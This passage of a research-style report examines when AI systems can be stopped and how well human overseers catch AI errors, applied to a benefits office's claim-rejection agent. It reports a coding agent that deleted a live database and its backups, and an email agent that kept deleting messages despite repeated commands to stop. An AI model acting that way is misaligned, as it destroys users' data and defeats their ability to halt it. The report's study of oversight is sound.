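| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
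| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

This makes sense for a car, which has to recognise a pedestrian within a second or two, whatever the law allows. But Perez uses "agent" for any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. Of the 30 agents without a technical stop, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. The benefits office can disconnect its agent from the mail system with existing technology, so a result based mainly on vehicles and robots is a poor guide to what the office lacks.

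Agents were also more likely to be halted than other systems (32% versus 18%). Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Licensing may also play a part, since a regulator can suspend a driverless car's permit but chatbots have no similar permit to suspend.

### How the deepfake rule affects the result

Both models followed a rule to classify harm from AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms, such as deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), as a case of missing legal authority. Perez reasons that victims mainly lack a right to have the content removed, especially across borders. But Perez acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, and a reader who considers that the main obstacle would classify many of these cases as technical.

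Perez tested the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement between the models. The share of legal gaps fell from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on how those cases were then counted. This test is too mild because the models also applied the rule when classifying cases. Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 cases and Codex in 322, with both citing it in 249, so at least one model relied on it in 404. Excluding those cases leaves 102 legal gaps and 126 technical ones.

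Some of the 404 would count as legal gaps under any sensible rule, since a law on removing fake images would help. But the claim that authority is missing four times as often as technology depends mostly on how one classifies deepfakes. The high shares for economic, societal and informational harm also depend on this, because most deepfake cases fall into those groups.

### Which findings survive

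The two models agreed moderately well on what stopped each system, giving the same answer in 80% of incidents, and much less well on what could have stopped it, where they gave the same answer in 60%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, particularly when most answers are "no stop". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez reviewed 24 difficult or serious incidents on which they had agreed, and five needed correcting.

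Most publicly reported harms were not stopped, and no plausible amount of coding error would change that finding. The share that was not stopped is 80% under Perez's rules, about 86% if the contested cases are classified the other way, and 83% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically.

The evidence does not support the finding that authority matters more than technology for AI in general, or at least does not support any particular ratio between them. The opposite finding for agents that did physical harm is more believable, because the difference is large (22 lacked technology and two lacked authority) and the deepfake rule hardly affects it. However, Perez did not plan this comparison in advance, and it relies on the labels for autonomy and type of harm, on which the models agreed least.

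Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied software more closely in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They classified 695 incidents from the same database and a similar one, using human coders, who agreed more often than Perez's models did. In 81 incidents, users had no easy way to pause, redirect or restrict the system. The system was leading the work in 36 of these, and a person was taking part at each step in the other 45.

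Some of their cases show why the authority to stop a system may not be enough. A Cursor coding agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. An agent built with the software OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Wang and colleagues argue that what a user can stop or undo depends on how the agent is set up, as well as on the underlying model. Operators control much of that set-up, so they have some control over whether an agent can be stopped. Their figures also come from reported incidents, so they don't show how common these failures are.

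### Do human overseers catch errors?

A fault has to be noticed before anyone can decide to stop the system, and organisations rely heavily on people to notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents said that people approve most AI actions before they take effect.

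In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are unable to do the checking that such policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because the presence of a person makes those systems look safe.

A recent experiment supports the first part of that argument. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

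At that rate, the caseworkers who approve rejections would be a weak safeguard. Suppose 15 of the agent's 300 recommended rejections a day are wrong. Caseworkers who caught 39% would stop about six, and nine households a day would lose a benefit they were entitled to. Caseworkers know housing claims better than most participants knew the test problems, so they might do better, but the office could not tell from their confidence whether they do.

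Medical experiments show how professionals respond when a machine disagrees with them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the most alarming results, from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a much higher error rate than a hospital should accept.

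In a 2026 trial with a real model, *PulmoFoundation*, which analyses lung tissue images, readers who had been correct without the model adopted its mistake in about 31% or more of the cases where it was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports only 12 such changes in 5,264 assisted readings, while readers corrected 477 of their own errors with the model's help. The 12 are a small share of all readings because the model was wrong in only 120. In at least 81 of those 120, the reader had also been wrong without it, which leaves at most 39 readings in which the model could have misled a correct reader.

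An operator needs both figures. The first shows that pathologists made fewer errors with the model than without it, and the second shows that they do not reliably catch the model's errors. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because researchers calculate rates using different denominators.

In another experiment, the advice did slightly more harm than good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that medical experts changed their minds in 67 of 560 assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 (about 7% of all the estimates) introduced one. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

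People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A caseworker who overrules the agent whenever a claimant sounds upset would also make the office's decisions worse. This is why the account of effective oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the risks that people introduce by intervening.

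Green's critique is therefore right about the danger but too broad if it means that overseers never help. How much they help varies with the task, how the system presents its advice and whether they have to justify their decisions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes. Most of the evidence comes from short, artificial tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces. The experiments also measure whether people spot or correct an error, which is easier than halting a system that colleagues depend on.

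### What makes oversight work better

In the coding experiment, people readily dealt with defects that made an automatic check fail. The benefits office can use this by making hidden errors visible. For example, if the agent recommends rejecting a claim because a document is missing, ordinary software can search for the document and show a warning if it finds it. The warning should give a specific reason to doubt the recommendation, because general alertness doesn't last. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

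Caseworkers also need time and knowledge of the subject. Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and about six minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to fix the code, so longer reviews won't necessarily produce the same improvement. Skilled programmers caught more defects than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference. This suggests that years of work on housing claims would help the office's caseworkers more than a course on using AI.

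*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. If caseworkers did this for all 300 recommended rejections, the recommendations would lose most of their purpose. Doing it for a random 30 would take five hours a day, at ten minutes each. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show how often the agent is wrong and how often caseworkers change their minds once they see its answer.

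The same work advises asking for a written reason when people agree with the machine as well as when they disagree. Otherwise agreeing is less work, and a tired caseworker will drift towards it. Somebody should also check a sample of the approvals, and managers shouldn't judge caseworkers by the number of claims they finish, because caseworkers who lose a bonus for reading carefully will soon read less carefully.

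AI explanations are less dependable than they sound. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently make people less likely to accept wrong advice and sometimes make people trust it more. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly found that human judges were hard to help when they could see the answer of a system that was usually right. An explanation can still help if it refers to something the caseworker can check, such as a page in the tenancy agreement.

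An operator choosing between systems should compare how much human review each one needs, because accuracy alone can mislead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 2,000 claims a day, a difference of that size would mean 192 fewer claims to check each day.

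The office can test how well caseworkers catch errors by adding invented claims with wrong recommendations to their daily work and making sure no letters are sent for them. Five a day would take 50 minutes to review and give 100 test cases in 20 working days. If caseworkers catch 60 of them, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Caseworkers should see their results, because participants in the coding experiment improved from 28% to 51% after feedback on the first round, although their confidence became no more accurate. If caseworkers still miss half the errors after several months, the director can't count their approval as a safeguard and should stop the agent from recommending rejections.
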